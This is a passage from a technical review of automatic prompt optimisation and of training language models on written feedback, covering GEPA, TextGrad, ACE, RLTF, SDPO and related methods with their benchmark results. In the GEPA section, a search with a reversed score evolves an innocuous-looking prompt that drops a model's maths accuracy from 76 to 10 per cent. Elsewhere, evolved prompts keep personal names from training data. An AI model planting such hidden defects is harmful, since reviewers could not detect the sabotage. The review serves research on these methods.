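The correct answers mattered little in AppWorld because the agent's code either ran or produced an error, which gave the reflector usable feedback. The finance average combines two tasks with different results. Without correct answers, accuracy still rose from 67.5 to 83.0 per cent on the calculations, but only from 70.7 to 71.1 on the labelling task. When the agent instead learned during the test, answering each question before it updated the playbook, labelling accuracy without correct answers fell to 67.3. A wrong label produces no error message, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to misleading items that entered the playbook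 unchecked.

Without a separate reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE still averaged 55.1 on AppWorld, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the remaining part of the method, a growing list of separate lessons. The full method needed 357 rollouts, compared with 1,434 for GEPA, in part because ACE doesn't test each revision of the prompt before adopting it. Without that test, a bad lesson can misguide the agent until the lesson has been marked harmful enough times.

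### Criticism as a gradient

ACE adds to an agent's instructions, while other methods edit the existing ones. When an agent has several modules, these methods need a way to choose which module's prompt to change. Suppose the shop splits its refund agent into a *reader* that summarises the order record, a *decider* that approves or refuses the refund, and a *writer* that answers the customer. If the writer makes the customer a wrong promise, the error may have come from the reader or the decider.

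*TextGrad* (2024), by Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, borrows its solution from the training of neural networks. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. In neural networks, *backpropagation* starts from the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how each earlier quantity contributed to it. TextGrad does the same with comments. It represents the agent as a graph in which each output points back to the inputs that produced it. For the late refund, the backward pass might go like this:

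1. A model evaluates the final message: "The shop doesn't owe this refund."
2. It passes a comment back to the decider's output: "The decision should have been a refusal, because the purchase was 94 days old."
3. It passes a comment back to the reader's summary: "The summary should state the purchase date, which the decider needs."
4. A model rewrites the prompts of the modules in the light of these comments.

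Each comment is called a "textual gradient". *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) adds that the model writing the comments is typically stronger than the one doing the task, and that comments from several rounds can be listed one after another in the prompt.

The comparison is right about the order of work. Feedback on the decider has to exist before anyone can say what the reader should have supplied, and each module receives a comment on its own contribution instead of a general complaint. The difficulty begins with what a gradient promises. If $L(\theta)$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the slope for every weight, and a small step of size $\eta$ against it has a predictable effect:

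$$L(\theta - \eta \nabla L) \approx L(\theta) - \eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

A small enough step against a nonzero gradient reduces the error, but there is no such guarantee when a model edits a prompt in response to a written comment. The comment has no magnitude, the edit has no step size, and the advice may be wrong. Comments also can't be summed exactly, as numerical gradients can. If two comments are "keep the message short" and "explain the refund rule in full", the model that edits the prompt must use judgement to resolve the conflict.

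A comment on a prompt also doesn't identify which words to change. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) therefore first asks a model to mark the passage responsible for the error, then restricts the rewrite to that passage. Feedback can also miss interactions between inputs. The slope of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, so a true gradient for one input depends on the current value of the other. According to *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024), TextGrad's formal scheme comments on each input without considering the other inputs. A reviewer working this way might demand that the reader's summary quote the 30-day limit, even though the decider's instructions already include it.

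In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the gradient analogy through experiments and case studies. They found that textual gradient methods often improve performance, but that the analogy doesn't accurately explain the methods' behaviour. So a developer can use the backward pass to organise the criticism, but needs a separate test to find out whether the edited prompt is better.

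### GEPA: rewriting prompts and testing them

Testing is central to GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat the improvement of prompts as an evolutionary search. A *candidate* is a complete set of prompts, one for each module. The search begins with a pool containing only the original candidate, and it splits the available tasks into a feedback set, from which the reviewer learns, and a selection set, which serves only for scoring. Each round has seven steps:

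1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules, taking the modules in rotation.
3. Run the parent on three tasks drawn at random from the feedback set.
4. Collect a score and a written explanation for each run.
5. Show the reviewer the module's prompt, the trajectories, the scores and the explanations, and have it write a new prompt for that module.
6. Run the new candidate on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
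7. If it passes, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

The explanation in step 4 comes from the *feedback function*. An ordinary metric returns only a number, although the program that computes it often produces informative text along the way. For instance, a compiler prints an error message before the test returns a 0. GEPA keeps that text. For questions that require several documents, its feedback function lists the documents the agent has yet to find. For a test of instruction-following, it lists the constraints the answer met and missed. The shop's checking program could report an unexpected payment of 80 euros along with its 0. The reviewer can then work from the program's findings instead of guessing what went wrong. Where a program produces little explanatory text, a developer can add explanations from human graders.

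Step 5 is the *reflective mutation*, which responds to observed failures instead of being random like biological mutation. It changes one module at a time, so it is easier to tell what caused a rise in the score.

The test on three tasks uses few rollouts but is unreliable. If a rewrite has no effect and the agent succeeds at each task half the time by chance, the second set of runs will still beat the first in about 34 per cent of cases. Chance can also make a useful rewrite fail. The test saves rollouts because a rejected candidate uses only six, including the parent's three, while an accepted one uses a further 300 on a selection set of 300 tasks. In the HotpotQA experiment, the budget of 6,871 rollouts was enough for at most 21 accepted candidates. GEPA uses most of its rollouts for this scoring rather than for producing feedback.

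### What the evolved prompts contain

HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent searches once with the original question, summarises what it finds and then searches again. The module that writes the second query started with this prompt:

> Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query.

After the search with GPT-4.1 mini, the prompt ran to several hundred words. It now explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the missing article often concerns a broader or related subject mentioned in the summary. It also warned against an obvious waste of the second search:

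> Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1.

This is a usable rule in Ray and Goyal's sense because it pairs a clear situation with an action. The evolved prompt also includes a specific case in which the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region. The agent should then search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". This case seems to be left over from a training question. The reviewer's instructions encourage such leftovers because they require it to record all specialised facts about the task that the agent might lack later.

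The leftover does no harm on HotpotQA, but a similar one is more awkward in PUPA, a benchmark in which the agent rewrites private requests so that an outside model can help without learning personal details. The first revision of the agent's prompt raised the score on the selection set from 82.26 to 90.99, and two more raised it to 94.67. A later version of the prompt explains how to remove names and gives a person's full name as an example, apparently from a training request. A company that ran the same search on real customers' messages could end up with personal data in its prompt.

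### Choosing a parent, with numbers

A simple search would always pick the candidate with the highest average as the next parent. Agrawal and colleagues found that it then tends to get stuck, spending its budget on small variations of one early success. GEPA instead looks for candidates that do best on particular tasks. In this invented example, three candidates have scores on four selection tasks:

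| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Tasks with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |

A leads on task 1, B leads on task 2, and they tie on tasks 3 and 4. C has the best mean but leads nowhere, so it can't be a parent. GEPA draws the parent at random from the rest, in proportion to the number of tasks $f$ on which each has the top score:

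$$P(A) = \frac{f(A)}{f(A) + f(B)} = \frac{3}{3 + 3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

B has the same chance. Before the draw, GEPA removes any candidate that another *dominates*, meaning the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A fourth candidate scoring 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 would tie for the best score on tasks 2 and 3, but GEPA would remove it because B dominates it. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto front*.

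GEPA passes over C because A's prompts must contain something useful for task 1, and B's something useful for task 2. A descendant that combined the two strengths would average 0.65, while C does worse than A on task 1 and worse than B on task 2. If the budget ran out at this point, GEPA would still return C, because it chooses the final candidate by its mean score over the selection set.

C's odd position depends on partial scores. If every task were scored 0 or 1, the candidate with the best mean would always be a possible parent. It would have the top score on every task it solved, and no other candidate could dominate it, because that would require a better mean.

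Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the search unchanged. Sampling from the Pareto front raised the average score by 12.44 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.05 for always taking the best candidate and 5.11 for keeping the best four. On the instruction-following benchmark, always taking the best candidate lowered the score from 36.90 to 30.44.

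### Merging, and how well the search works

GEPA can also merge two candidates. If one line of descent has improved the refund agent's reader and another has improved its decider, the merge takes the new reader from the first and the new decider from the second. Both candidates must be on the Pareto front and score at least as well as their common ancestor, and neither may descend from the other. If both lines have changed the same module, the merge takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate.

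The table shows the average over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, covering document search, fact checking, instruction-following, privacy and two sets of mathematics problems. MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and solved examples. Trace, like TextGrad, revises prompts in response to feedback on execution.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 53.03 |
| Trace | 56.30 |
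| MIPROv2 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 66.36 |

These scores come from test tasks outside both the feedback and selection sets, so they avoid the inflation that affects Shalev and colleagues' best-of-ten prompts. All the methods had similar budgets. TextGrad and Trace received the same feedback as GEPA except for comments on individual modules, which they couldn't use, so part of GEPA's lead may come from more precise feedback rather than a better search.

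Merging was less reliable than the rest of GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average score from 54.85 to 52.40, and the instruction-following score fell to 28.23, well below the original prompts' score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the merges, since they used the same merge settings for both models. Without merging, GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks with this model, though it gained little in Ray and Goyal's text games.

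The search optimizes whatever score it is given. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the score and asked for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt mixed remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the formatting instructions. Accuracy dropped from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A developer checking an evolved prompt for errors could easily miss such a defect, because every sentence in the prompt is harmless.

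GEPA and ACE also take opposite approaches to prompt length. GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which Agrawal and colleagues count as an advantage because short prompts are cheaper and faster to run. Zhang and colleagues object that optimisers that favour short prompts drop details an agent needs, such as the quirks of a particular tool. They also report that reusing stored text can reduce the cost of long prompts. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider had already processed and stored 91.8 per cent of the input, which cut the bill for input by 82.6 per cent.

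Much of this disagreement comes from considering different tasks. An agent that operates many unfamiliar applications needs detailed instructions, while Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that HotpotQA may need only a few general ones. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) instead lets the length vary by task, from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and claims higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

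### Feedback for one agent in a team

GEPA updates modules in rotation, so it sometimes rewrites a prompt that didn't contribute to the failure. Two methods from 2026 first try to identify which part of the system caused the failure.

Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, consider teams of agents that share a single reward. If one of two cooks in a simulated kitchen blocks the counter, both receive the same low score, and general feedback may lead the other cook to abandon a sound strategy. LangMARL gives a central reviewer the whole team's trajectory $\tau$ and has it write a separate assessment for each agent $i$. A second model turns the assessment $C_i$ into a proposed change to that agent's text policy $\pi_i$:

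$$C_i = \text{Critic}(\tau, i), \qquad \Delta\pi_i = \text{Propose}(\pi_i, C_i)$$

The system repeats this over several trajectories. A model looks for recurring proposals, resolves contradictions and drops suggestions that fit only one episode. Another model then revises the policy once. Only the reviewer needs to see everything. After the revision, each agent acts on its own observations and instructions.

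The table compares LangMARL with the strongest of seven alternatives in each test, after five rounds of learning. Yao's team used GPT-3.5-turbo for questions, mathematics and programming, and GPT-4o-mini for the games. In Pistonball, a row of pistons has to move a ball, and each piston has information only about its own surroundings.

| Test | Best alternative | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Reflexion, 59.1% | 60.2% |
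| Mathematics | TextGrad, 53.8% | 56.0% |
| HumanEval | Reflexion, 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Kitchen where the cooks must pass items | Reflexion, 138.5 | 148.9 |
| Ring-shaped kitchen | TextGrad, 163.8 | 184.4 |
| Pistonball, 10 pistons | TextGrad, 33.5 | 37.2 |
| Pistonball, 16 pistons | TextGrad, 10.1 | 17.2 |
| Pistonball, 20 pistons | TextGrad, 14.3 | 22.9 |

The lead is small on ordinary language tasks and largest, in relative terms, in the teams of 16 and 20 pistons, where it is hard to judge any one member from a shared score. When Yao and colleagues replaced the individual assessments with a single shared one, results fell in both games and learning became less stable. In the programming task, two agents that started with the same general instructions took on different jobs, one writing the code and the other checking it. In large teams, however, collecting more trajectories stopped helping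 after a while, and the researchers expect trouble in work such as software development, where hundreds of steps can separate a mistake from its result.

### Feedback for one module

*NLPG* (Natural-Language Policy Gradients; Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the modules of a single agent, using a backward pass taken from TextGrad. A reviewer starts at the failed answer, follows the recorded connections between modules and writes a correction for any module that the evidence links to the failure. It stops when it has no evidence to trace the failure further.

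The correction doesn't go straight into a prompt. NLPG first gathers identical corrections from different runs and ranks them:

$$w = \frac{n}{N} \times \kappa$$

Here $n$ is the number of failed runs that support the correction, $N$ is normally the number of evaluated runs involving that module, and $\kappa$ is the reviewer's confidence that the advice is reusable. A correction that arose in 6 of 40 runs with a confidence of 0.8 gets a score of 0.12. One that arose in only one of the 40 gets at most 0.025, however confident the reviewer is. This scoring protects against rules that fit only one case, such as refusing refunds on headphones bought on 2 March.

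The remaining corrections form a new version of the module's rules. NLPG adopts it only if the agent improves on separate validation tasks without getting too much worse elsewhere. Each module then receives its three or four best-ranked rules. The writer never receives rules meant for the reader, which keeps every prompt short.

Liu and colleagues report that NLPG with Qwen3 8B averages 59.00 across HotpotQA, the instruction-following test IFBench and a fact-checking benchmark, compared with 51.09 for GEPA. With GPT-4.1 mini, NLPG averages 63.33 and GEPA with merging averages 59.43. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the GEPA figures are identical to those published by Agrawal and colleagues, whose IFBench test had 294 examples, while the one used for NLPG had 150.

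Liu's team also tested NLPG on those 150 examples with parts removed. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points without the written corrections and by 3.3 points when the method no longer attributed errors to particular modules. These drops amount to eight and five answers, so their sizes are uncertain. The result was clearer on 152 questions about long conversations, where removing the agent's learned rules lowered accuracy by 11.84 points.

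The most informative experiment measured the quality of the diagnosis separately from its effect. The reviewer usually identified the right type of broken constraint in IFBench answers, scoring 82 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Liu's team then gave Qwen3 8B its failed answers and instructions based on the reviewer's diagnoses, and asked for a revision. The model repaired 8 of 91 answers. When the team named the failed constraints outright and asked the model to check each one, it repaired 7. For a model of this size, the obstacle was often carrying out the correction. None of the successful repairs involved the constraints on repetition, sentences or particular words, many of which apply to the whole answer.

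## How can feedback be trained into the weights, and when does that fail?

Developers can train an agent on feedback instead of keeping the feedback in its prompt. The aim is for the agent to act, given only the original prompt, as it would if the prompt also contained the feedback.

### Why ordinary training does little for the first attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning on dialogues of attempt, feedback and revision rewards both answers. Song and colleagues write the quantity that this training maximises as

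$$J_{\text{dialogue}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1)\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original prompt, $y_0$ the first answer and $y_1$ the revised answer. The agent writes $y_1$ from a longer prompt $x_1$, which contains $x_0$, $y_0$ and the feedback. When a revision succeeds, training makes it more probable given $x_1$. The refund agent would learn to refuse late refunds after a reviewer has told it to count the days. But the next customer's conversation starts from $x_0$, without the reviewer's two sentences, and nothing in the formula makes the revised answer more probable given $x_0$. Training adjusts the probability of the first answer using that answer's own reward, much as it would without any feedback.

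Song's team tested feedback training on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Training with GRPO on whole feedback dialogues raised the accuracy of first answers from 0.058 to 0.352. GRPO on single attempts, without feedback, raised it to 0.373. The feedback therefore didn't improve first answers beyond what training on the reward alone achieved.

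### Training the first attempt on the revised answer

Song and colleagues call their approach *RL from Text Feedback* (RLTF) and propose two methods for improving first answers. One of them, RLTF-SD, uses *self-distillation*, which means training a model to behave without the feedback as it behaves with the feedback in its prompt. The agent writes the revised answer $y_1$ from the long prompt $x_1$, but the update changes the probability of that answer from the short prompt $x_0$:

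$$\nabla \ell = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ determines whether the revised answer becomes more or less probable, and by how much. If the refund agent writes a successful refusal with the reviewer's help, training makes the agent more likely to write that refusal when no reviewer has commented.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward to get the advantage. The usual choice in GRPO would be the mean reward of the revised answers. That works badly if the feedback is good. Suppose there are eight revisions and each has a 0.95 chance of success. The group produces no update if all eight receive the same reward, which happens with probability

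$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66$$

Every advantage is therefore zero in about 66 per cent of groups. In nearly all of these, all eight revisions are correct, and the agent learns nothing from them even if its first attempts usually fail.

RLTF-SD subtracts the mean reward of the first attempts instead:

$$A_i = r'_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

Here $r'_i$ is the reward of revision $i$, and $r_1$ to $r_N$ are the rewards of the $N$ first attempts. If about 30 per cent of first attempts succeed, the baseline is about 0.3. Each correct revision then has an advantage of about 0.7, even when every revision is correct, and each wrong one has about −0.3. The advantage of a correct revision shrinks as the first attempts improve, and reaches zero when they all succeed and the agent no longer needs the lesson. If every first attempt and every revision fails, this baseline gives no signal either.

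A second design choice is how to handle the mismatch between the two prompts. The agent wrote the revision from one prompt but the update applies to another, so strictly the algorithm should multiply each update by the ratio $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$. This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the answer. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1 per cent less probable without the feedback, the product is about 0.00004, and if each is 1 per cent more probable, it is about 21,000. A few answers can therefore dominate the training. Song and colleagues found that leaving the ratio out gave more stable training and better results than including or capping it, although the update is then no longer an exact estimate of the gradient they want.

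The simplest alternative is to train the model to imitate only the correct revisions, as Scheurer and colleagues did using human comments. In Song's framework, this is equivalent to setting the baseline to zero, so failed revisions contribute nothing. This method did worse than RLTF-SD in Song's tests.

### Training the agent to predict the feedback

The other method, RLTF-FM, treats the feedback as text to learn. After each answer, the model receives a prompt asking for a critique, and training makes the reviewer's actual critique more probable. Given the six steps of the refund trajectory, the agent would learn to write that the payment at step 4 ignored the purchase date. This runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the dialogue:

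$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{dialogue}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big]$$

In this formula $c_h$ is the reviewer's critique of answer $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts.

Song and colleagues argue that learning to criticise an answer can improve the next one because both abilities depend on the same internal representations. When success is rare, critiques also provide training examples sooner than the reward does. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to get one useful example from the reward, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique. Song and colleagues' proofs cover a simplified model trained on a fixed set of attempts, so they make the explanation plausible but don't establish it for full-scale training.

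The model can also use its own critiques after training. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, models trained with RLTF-FM improved more from revising than models trained only on rewards did, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### What RLTF achieved

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reviewer was Qwen3-235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters. The table shows the quality of first answers without feedback. Scores are accuracies from 0 to 1, except on LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10. For the two mathematics tests, MATH500 and the competition AIME24, the models trained on a separate problem set called DAPO.

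| Test | Before training | GRPO, single attempts | GRPO, dialogues | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

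The gains are very large on puzzles but small on AIME24, where RLTF-SD leads single-attempt GRPO by about one problem out of 30, and by half that with a different training set. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles are of the same kind, so feedback on one puzzle is directly useful for the next. Binary Matrix is an exception to their general finding, because training on dialogues alone was enough to raise the score of first answers from almost zero to 0.950.

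One experiment tested whether the content of the feedback mattered by replacing the critique with a single sentence saying whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD did clearly worse with this sentence on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With ordinary dialogue training, the first answers on Knights and Knaves were about equally good with either kind of feedback, as one would expect if that training doesn't carry the feedback over to the first attempt.

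In some examples, the critique got the learner to stop a habit that had persisted under rewards alone, such as declaring every problem impossible. Because the reviewer is so much stronger than the learner, its critiques could also pass on knowledge the learner lacks, as GPT-4's did in the earlier experiments on training a reviewer. The main comparison doesn't include training Llama directly on Qwen's answers, so it can't show how much of the benefit is specific to criticism. The tasks also call for a single answer rather than a series of tool calls.

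### Scoring the original answer again

RLTF-SD has to generate a revision before it can learn from it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the feedback without generating anything more. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The agent writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $g$, such as an error message.
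3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, reads through the original answer and computes how probable it finds each possible next token at every position.
4. Training moves the probabilities without feedback towards those with feedback.

Papers call the model with the extra information the *teacher* and the model without it the *student*, although both usually have the same weights. The loss adds up the differences between them over all positions $t$ in the answer:

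$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, g, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before position $t$. The stopgrad operator keeps the teacher fixed during the update, because otherwise training could reduce the divergence by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

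Minimising this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible token $v$ at each position:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, g, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that at step 4, the token that begins a call to the refund tool has a probability of 0.40. With the reviewer's feedback in the refund agent's prompt, that probability falls to 0.02. The token's advantage is $\log(0.02/0.40) \approx -3.0$, so training makes the payment much less likely. If the feedback raises the probability of the token that begins a polite refusal from 0.10 to 0.70, that token's advantage is about +1.9, even though the agent never wrote it. If the feedback doesn't change the probability of a token in the order lookup at step 2, that token's advantage is zero. Under GRPO, every token in the failed attempt had the same penalty of −0.58.

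The main test with informative feedback used Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback came from the code environment, which reported runtime errors and failed tests, and from the model's own correct answers to the same problem when it had produced any. No reviewing model was used.

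Hübotter and colleagues compared feedback from the environment's output, such as error messages, with feedback from correct answers in runs of 60 training steps. Accuracy was 39.9 per cent with the output alone, 42.6 with correct answers alone and 48.3 with both. Adding the output to correct answers therefore raised accuracy by almost six points, but the output alone showed no advantage over GRPO, which reached 41.2 per cent in the longer main run. Including the failed answer in the teacher's feedback lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 44.5 per cent, because the teacher then tended to stay close to that answer.

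A further experiment averaged all of an answer's token advantages into a single number, which removes SDPO's ability to assign credit within the answer. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method did, so both the extra information and the finer credit assignment contributed to SDPO's advantage.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that the same 131 problems were used for both training and evaluation. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. GRPO was trained under the same conditions, so the comparison between the methods is fair, but the 48.8 per cent figure does not estimate accuracy on new problems.

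SDPO also depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It did only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the two methods' advantage estimates, with most of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model and slightly hurt the larger ones.

SDPO can train a model on a single hard problem until the model solves it. GRPO learns nothing from its attempts until one succeeds. On problems where 64 attempts had less than a 3 per cent chance of including a correct answer, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

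### Four other routes into the weights

**Asking for good feedback.** A *feedback-conditional policy*, the method of *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, reverses the usual order. Training places the reviewer's comment before the task and teaches the model to reproduce the answer that earned it:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, g)\big]$$

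A poor answer is useful here because it shows the model what "incoherent and incomplete" looks like. After training, the developer puts a favourable comment in the prompt, and the model writes an answer to match. The model then trains further on answers produced this way and the new comments they receive. It learns what the comments mean, since it scored 68.5 per cent on MATH500 with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1 per cent with a damning one.

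With Qwen2.5-7B as the learner and GPT-5-nano as the reviewer, this method averaged 38.7 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. The method scored 35.3 with one weight update per batch of answers instead of four, so it roughly matches GRPO at best. It is meant to work without a program that checks answers, but the researchers needed such a check here to choose one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem for the initial training.

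**Rewarding parts of an answer.** *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase in a critique to the passage it refers to and converts the phrase into a reward for that passage. A critic's objection to the payment would lower the reward for step 4 but not for the order lookup. Song and colleagues object that this kind of conversion still reduces the text to numbers, even though it produces more of them.

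**Reflecting between attempts.** *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* has the model write a reflection between two attempts at a task and uses reinforcement learning to improve both attempts. The model then learns to imitate the successful second attempts when given only the original prompt. This last step is the main difference from RLTF-SD, since it imitates only the good answers instead of weighing good and bad ones against a baseline.

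**Learning to act like people.** Correctness is harder to define when a model has to play a customer, a student or a character in a novel. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called DITTO on ten such tasks. A judge scores the model's first answer and explains its faults, and the model writes a second answer with this explanation in the prompt. GRPO then compares first and second answers in one group, so that first answers improve along with second answers. An extra round of GRPO trains the model to use feedback better.

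DITTO averaged 0.726 across the ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for ordinary GRPO and 0.533 before training. GPT-5-nano judged most of the tasks but averaged only 0.469 when it attempted them itself, so the reviewer was not a stronger performer than the agent, unlike in the RLTF experiments. Because GPT-5-nano also judged most of the open-ended tests, part of the gain there may come from fitting its preferences. That can't explain the improvement from 0.47 to 0.61 in TwinVoice, a multiple-choice test of whether the model can pick the reply a particular person would write, although each score is based on only 100 questions.

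The judge's comments changed as the agent improved. In a simulated negotiation, the judge at first criticised dismissive language and the lack of any path to a sale. By the hundredth training step, the agent was proposing elaborate bonus schemes, and the judge told it to make a simpler offer.

### Failures under written feedback

Some failures arise from the comments themselves. In the experiments with feedback-conditional policies, favourable comments often praised an answer for being concise. The model then wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and trained on the result. Answers kept shrinking and training became unstable. When the researchers removed comments about length from the prompts used to generate answers, the answers grew longer and the instability disappeared. Each comment may have been reasonable, since many answers are too long, but training applied the same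 preference in every round and nothing signalled when an answer was short enough.

In a second failure, Sun and colleagues tried SDPO on Sotopia, a test of social skill in conversations between two agents, using a judge's comments as feedback. SDPO alone collapsed on most measures. The exception was keeping secrets, possibly only because a model that no longer holds a useful conversation has fewer chances to reveal one. Adding GRPO's reward improved the results, but they stayed below DITTO's. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* also did worse than DITTO, and Sun's team suspects that imitation without a baseline is unstable when the feedback is noisy.

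SDPO's formula may partly explain the collapse. The loss contains no reward, so training follows whatever change the feedback produces in the teacher's probabilities, whether or not that change would improve the result. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge this bias. An error message that names the faulty line limits the damage because it is accurate and specific, but a remark that a negotiator was too theatrical is much easier to interpret in a harmful way. DITTO and RLTF-SD both score the revised answer before learning from it, which can filter out bad advice.

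For a developer with an imperfect reviewer, this difference matters more than how finely credit is assigned. However, the evidence for it is one ablation on one benchmark, and nobody in these studies deliberately trained on false critiques to compare their effect on each method.

### Reference solutions can train away useful doubt

Most detailed studies of when this training fails give the teacher a *reference solution* (a correct answer or a full successful attempt) instead of a critique. A solution gives the teacher an advantage without explaining what the student did wrong, so the results apply only indirectly to a reviewer's comments. However, the training method is the same, and a critique that reveals the answer may have similar effects.

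Kim and colleagues examined how such a solution affects a model's reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time, and varied the information in its prompt. They counted how often the model used ten words that typically express doubt or a change of mind, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

| In the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
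|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Also a solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Also an answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Also the full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the solution has little reason to hesitate. If a student learns to imitate this confidence but has to work without the solution, it may commit to a wrong approach that it would have caught had it doubted itself.

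Kim's team tested this by training the model on each of two sets of 800 correct answers. Training on answers written from the problem alone lowered its AIME24 accuracy from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while training on answers written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2 per cent. Since all the answers were correct, the harm must have come from the reasoning that led to their conclusions.

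The same pattern appeared with SDPO, where the student learns from its own attempts. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the model's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent on AIME24 and 15 per cent on AMC23, another competition. GRPO improved both scores slightly. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller, but accuracy still ended below its starting level.

Something else in the training might have caused both the shorter answers and the lower accuracy. To check, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words, applied to correct and incorrect answers alike. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the drop in accuracy. Other causes may also contribute, and the ten words don't cover every way of expressing uncertainty.

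These results seem to conflict with SDPO's successes, where answers became both shorter and better. In chemistry, for example, it raised the accuracy of Olmo3-7B-Instruct to 80.0 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the better of two GRPO versions, with answers up to eleven times shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the tasks. The chemistry questions come in the same six types in training and testing, and the programming test repeats its 131 problems. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use problems outside that set.

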